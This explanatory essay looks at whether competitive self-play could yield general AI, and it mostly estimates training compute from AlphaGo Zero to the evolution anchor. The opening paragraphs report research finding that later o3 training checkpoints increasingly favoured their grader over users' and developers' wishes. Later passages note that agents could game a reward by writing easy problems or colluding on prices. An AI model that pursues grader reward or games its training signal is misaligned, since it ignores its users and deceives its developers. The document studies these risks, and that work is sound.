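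Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek reward more generally. A *reward-seeking* model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that rewarding outcomes is the main cause, because paying attention to the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

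By the same reasoning, more varied training could favour reward-seeking. A trick that wins at poker is useless in a maze, but looking for what earns the reward helps in both.

If this reasoning is right, competition varied enough to produce general skills could also make reward-seeking more likely. XLand's agents became adaptable because they trained on a wide range of goals, and SPADE did better with six categories of skill (58.3) than with two (53.7). The o3 experiment cannot settle whether variety makes reward-seeking more likely, because it compared stages of a single training run. The concern applies to reinforcement learning as a whole, so varied problems written by people would carry the same risk. Proposer-solver systems could increase that risk by producing more variety than people can check.

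#### Whether richer games would reward cooperation

There is a good argument for Sutskever's prediction that open-ended games would reward cooperation, at least when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose an honest seller earns 3 from each sale, while a dishonest one earns 5 once and then loses the customer. If the customer returns after each honest sale with probability q, the honest seller expects to earn:

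3 + 3q + 3q² + … = 3/(1 − q)

This exceeds 5 when q is above 0.4. Honesty is therefore more profitable if customers can detect lies and are likely enough to come back. If customers cannot detect lies, the dishonest seller earns 5 every time, and open-endedness doesn't make honesty more profitable.

The networks that McNally and colleagues evolved give the argument some support, although defectors repeatedly exploited the cooperators. The main experiments with language models have hardly tested the argument. SPIRAL's games, including the negotiation game, are all zero-sum, so its players can never both gain. Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as future work.

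Agents that learn to cooperate with one another might still not serve people's interests. For example, two sellers could cooperate by agreeing to keep prices high. SPADE raises a similar concern about its own design. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's success could write easy problems, and both would collect high rewards while the solver learned nothing.

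## What it costs in computation

The case for competition also depends on whether anyone can afford the computation. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a computer. A training run costs:

C = N · T · (w + a + l)

*N* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of steps of experience each one collects. For each agent and step, *w* is the computation needed to simulate the world, *a* is the computation needed to run the policy to choose an action, and *l* is the computation needed to train the policy on that step. Agents in the same world share the computation needed to simulate it.

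In a simple neural network with P weights, choosing an action takes about 2P floating-point operations (FLOP), because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the step takes about 6P, because the algorithm runs the network again and then works backwards through it to calculate how to change each weight. An agent with 10 million weights therefore uses about 80 million FLOP per step. If 100 such agents each collect 10 billion steps, their networks use 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A modern AI chip with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in principle do that in a day. The best-known game-playing programs needed hundreds or thousands of times as much.

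### What real runs used

In AlphaGo Zero's case, the reason was search. Simulating a Go board costs almost nothing, but the program examined 1,600 continuations before each move and ran its network on nearly all of them. The network applied about 24 million weights at each of the board's 361 points, so running it once cost:

2 × 24 million × 361 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The three-day training run produced 4.9 million games. At roughly 200 moves per game, playing them cost:

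4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10²² FLOP

Training the network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions took only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.3% of the computation used to produce the games it learned from.

| System | Experience | Computation, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 4.9 million games | about 3 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | about 3 × 10²³ |
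| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 180 days of training, spread over ten months | 6.7 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | about 400,000 years of play | about 10²³ |
| AdA (XLand) | 25 billion steps for a teacher, then four weeks of training for AdA | at most 2.4 × 10²² |
| Gigaflow (driving) | 1.6 billion kilometres | at most 2 × 10²¹ |

These figures are not equally reliable. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports OpenAI's own total for OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions in the five-against-five game. The total is 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days, where one petaFLOP/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero's longer run comes from repeating the calculation above for a network twice as deep. The AlphaStar figures are estimates by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has tried to forecast how much computation advanced AI will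 need.

The last two rows are upper limits that assume the chips always ran at full speed, which they never do. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA trained on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips for about five weeks and was still improving at the end. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their driver on one server with eight graphics chips in under ten days. Training the driver used less than a hundredth as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's longer run because it involved a small network, a simple world and no search.

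Training a population adds to the computation required. For the original XLand agents, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind wanted only the last generation but had to train all the earlier ones too.

Experience is harder to compare than computation. Cotra estimated that OpenAI Five played 7,000 years of Dota 2, while OpenAI announced a figure of 45,000. By either count, the program practised thousands of times longer than a professional player, who typically trains for a few years.

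### Comparing every agent with every other

Methods that rely on a complete table of results, such as PSRO, also have to pay for testing. Each of N agents has N − 1 possible opponents, and counting them all includes every match twice, so the number of pairings is:

N(N − 1)/2

Ten agents make 45 pairings, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. One game per pairing gives little information about which agent is stronger. After n games between equal players, the standard error of the measured win rate is 0.5/√n, or five percentage points after 100 games. Playing 100 games for every pairing of 1,000 agents would take 50 million games, about ten times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Halving the error would take four times as many games.

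Evaluating agents takes more computation in games with more players. There are 3.9 million ways to pick four players from a population of 100, so a researcher studying which alliances form would have to sample a tiny fraction of them. Ratings take less computation, since each agent needs to play only a few opponents, but they hide cycles. A league can run fewer games by estimating win rates from matches that its agents play anyway, but it then has the least data on rare pairings, which may include the ones that would reveal a weakness.

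### One result per game

A win or a loss also contains very little information. If the agent wins with probability p, the result carries this many bits on average:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a game gives an agent at most one bit of information, when it has an even chance of winning, and only 0.08 bits when it wins 99% of the time. One of AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so an agent learning only from the result would have used that much computation to gain at most one bit.

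Suppose an opening move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. To distinguish this from luck by two standard errors, a developer would need about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it. At AlphaGo Zero's compute per game, evaluating this one small improvement would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training is somewhat less wasteful because the same games provide evidence about many moves, but it has to work out which of the roughly 200 moves in a game contributed to the result.

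A language model gets much more feedback than AlphaGo Zero did for the same amount of computation. During pretraining it predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the text always supplies the right answer. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, so making each prediction and learning from it took about 10¹² FLOP. One of AlphaGo Zero's games took as much computation as 5,000 of these predictions, even though GPT-3's network was about 7,000 times larger.

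Cotra put the same point into a formula, which readers discuss on the Effective Altruism Forum in their replies to *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra’s report*:

training cost = F · H · D

F is the computation that the model uses per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs, which grows with the size of the model, and H here is the *horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience before the model gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback comes after an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. That is a serious problem for the society of agents that Sutskever imagined, in which an alliance or a reputation might take a simulated year, or about 30 million seconds, to bring any benefit.

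Developers have several ways to help agents learn more from each game. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better move to imitate in every position, but it multiplied the computation needed to play by about 1,600. Rewards for intermediate events, like those in Quake III, return some of the work to the designer. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* estimates that self-play by reinforcement learning takes billions of steps to reach human level. For larger networks that drive from images, it instead uses DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation. This gives feedback at every step, but it requires a good teacher from the start.

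### Faster simulators

Generating experience takes much less time than it used to because developers now run simulators on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of similar calculations at once. Earlier systems usually simulated the world on ordinary processors (CPUs) and ran the neural network on a GPU, so they had to copy data between the two at every step. When the GPU also simulates the world, the observations, actions and rewards stay on it, and it can run thousands of copies of the world in parallel. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that this cut training on sets of robot tasks from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one GPU.

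The ship-navigation simulator in *JaxNaviSim* (2026) runs 9.2 million steps per second on one Nvidia H100 chip with one controlled ship in each world, and 124 million when it controls every ship. The 9.2 million figure comes from replaying recorded actions without calculating everything a learner needs. With observations and collision checks included, the simulator runs 1.28 million steps per second. An earlier CPU simulator runs 207 steps per second, or 3,153 with 32 processes at once, so the new one is about 405 times as fast as the old one running 32 processes.

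More complicated worlds still take much more computation to simulate. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) describes a simulator for surgical robots. On one consumer graphics card, it reports 2.03 million steps per second for balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 for pushing a soft object that changes shape when touched. At those speeds, 100 billion steps would take 14 hours with the pole and more than four months with the soft object. Adding parallel copies of the soft-object world stops helping at around 512, compared with thousands for the pole.

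Driving has the same trade-off. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* observes that photorealistic simulators such as CARLA are too slow for the largest training runs, so Gigaflow and similar systems do without camera images. The worlds that take the least computation to simulate are often the ones with least to learn from, which is a problem for a proposal that needs rich worlds.

A faster simulator also speeds up only part of training. *ReForge* (2026) measured this for a program that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. With 64 copies of the world on a GPU, simulation took 59.5% of the time, running the policy 14.0% and updating it 23.9%. Even a simulator that took no time would have made training only 1/(1 − 0.595) ≈ 2.5 times faster. With so few copies, the GPU version trained at 0.4 times the speed of a single CPU process, because a GPU needs a lot of parallel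 work to run efficiently. Once simulation is fast enough, the agents' own networks limit the speed of training, and agents with richer abilities will probably need larger networks.

### Repeating evolution

If competition among animals produced human intelligence, developers could in principle obtain it by running the whole process again. Cotra estimated the cost in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Her forecast used several "anchors" from biology, and the *evolution anchor* assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

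- Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them as small as nematode worms.
- A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP/s.

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Using a full billion years would only triple the result. Worms account for most of the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would add a similar amount today, but people did not exist for nearly all of this period.

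Most of these animals were not human ancestors, but it makes sense to count them when estimating how much computation a search needs, because failed attempts use computation too. The other assumptions are shakier. Cotra assumed that modern worm populations are typical of past ones, converted neuron activity into arithmetic operations, and assumed that a developer's methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. She gave the anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast, and thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

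Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They took 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, a deliberately high figure, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Over a year of 3 × 10⁷ seconds, that comes to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

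The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The models that Shulman and Bostrom list need from about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying these out gives a lower end of 3 × 10⁴¹ rather than 3 × 10³⁸, so Cotra's 10⁴¹ is close to the low end of their estimate.

#### Reasons the bill could be smaller

Natural selection was not directed toward producing intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution acted on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Simulating an arms race can therefore waste computation. A developer could instead reward intelligence directly, avoid mutations that are always fatal, and set tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought such changes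 might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to decide between these figures.

Gradient learning should save more computation. A method that tested one change at a time would need 10 million trials to find which way to adjust each of 10 million weights. The backward pass through a network finds all 10 million directions with about twice the computation of running the network once. Evolution is faster than testing one change at a time, because many animals carry different mutations and sex combines them. The directions that reinforcement learning finds are also noisy, for the reasons given above. Both of these reduce the advantage of gradient learning, but it is still large.

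Cotra used AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, as evidence that training can be more efficient than natural selection. She estimated that the world's animals together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be less capable than a jellyfish. It plays StarCraft II extremely well but can't do most of what a jellyfish must do to stay alive, so the comparison shows how efficient training is at one narrow task.

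#### Reasons it could be larger

Sempere objected that Cotra counted the computation for simulating neurons but not for simulating their environment. AlphaGo's developers had to simulate a Go board as well as a network, and anyone repeating evolution would need to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. Sempere was unsure how detailed that environment would have to be. He estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, whereas one supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

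Even that supercomputer would add only 6 × 10³² FLOP if it ran for all 10¹⁶ seconds, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. The environment would add substantially to the total only if it had to be detailed at the scale of small animals. One commenter on Sempere's post allowed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment, somewhat less than the animals' brains use. That is nearly 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, about as much as a good graphics card provides, but only 4,000 FLOP/s for each of 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the equivalent of a modest graphics card, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

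Cotra expected the agents to need more computation than the world they live in. She noted that game-playing programs used about as much computation as the games they played, and that larger networks could still improve on the same games. The soft-object simulation shows that this depends on the game. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature, and suggested that a designer could build an artificial one that rewarded abstract reasoning. It would take less computation to run, but the designer would first have to know what to put in it.

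Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms that included numerical estimates. A blogger called meanderingmoose assumed the whole Earth must be simulated molecule by molecule, which takes 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun, converted it into computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated his calculation with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

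| Estimate | What it counts | Total, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy from the Sun, at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, mostly of worms | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Nervous systems, mostly of insects | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Energy from the Sun, at the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| meanderingmoose | Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

Ahuja and Schmidt propose 2 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper bound on how much computing living things could have done. The bound doesn't cover the computation needed to simulate their surroundings. For example, a computer would have to calculate where a falling stone lands, which in nature happens without any computation. Ahuja and Schmidt spent some 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve and gave up, so the largest uncertainty in the estimate remains.

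Time is a separate difficulty, because a computer must simulate each generation of an evolving population before the next. More chips allow a larger population, but they don't reduce the number of generations that must run in sequence.

#### What observers can learn from having evolved

All these estimates assume that one planet was enough for human-level intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which it evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it takes extraordinary luck and evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, as Ngo also argued, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. If it takes M planets on average, repeating the process would require an expected M × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

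Philosophers disagree about what follows, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone wakes up and discovers that her room is among the first ten. There are two main ways for her to reason:

- She can treat herself as a random sample from all the people who exist. Finding a low room number is certain after heads and has a chance of 1 in 100 after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
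- She can also count it in favour of tails that more people would then exist. Before she sees the number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low number cancels the advantage, and the two are equally likely.

If people think of themselves only as random members of all evolved intelligent beings, both possibilities predict what they see, so their own existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If they also favour possibilities with more observers, the odds that intelligence evolves easily rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in this example, enough to outweigh almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to reaching so strong a conclusion almost without looking at the world.

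Those who reject it can look for abilities that evolved more than once, since our existence as observers doesn't guarantee that any ability did. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Together with crows and elephants, they suggest that this degree of intelligence is not extremely hard to reach from such an ancestor. But nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and so did human-level intelligence, so the difficult steps could lie before that ancestor or beyond the intelligence of crows. Ahuja and Schmidt list Erdil's estimate that selection effects could multiply the anchor by up to a million, for a total of 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

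### The largest runs of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies no longer publish these figures for most models, so larger runs have probably taken place. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2026, probably that of Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is equivalent to about two minutes of evolution, and the evolution anchor is still about 80 trillion times larger.

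The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but the rate cannot last that long with anything like present hardware. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in 10,000 years. Nesov expects growth to slow well before then. He projects 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2031, or growth of a little under threefold per year.

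Language models needed far less computation than this. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. GPT-3 could write, translate and answer questions on most subjects, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Since they used similar amounts of computation, this difference in breadth came from what they learned from.

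Training a broadly capable model can now take less computation than training a superhuman Go player did in 2017. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. That is roughly half of what GPT-3 used, and it cost about $0.5 million.

The formula for total computation explains part of this. Training on text needs no simulated world, so w is close to zero. It also needs no population of opponents, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of once per game. The other part is that people had already done the computationally heavy work. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years by Cotra's estimate, and roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the thinking behind human culture took roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

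These results show that reaching broad ability does not require repeating evolution when human text is available, but not how much computation agents would need without that text. The largest pure self-play runs in the table used around 10²³ FLOP, several thousand times less than the biggest language models, so nobody has tested what a rich competitive world would produce with a 2026 computing budget.
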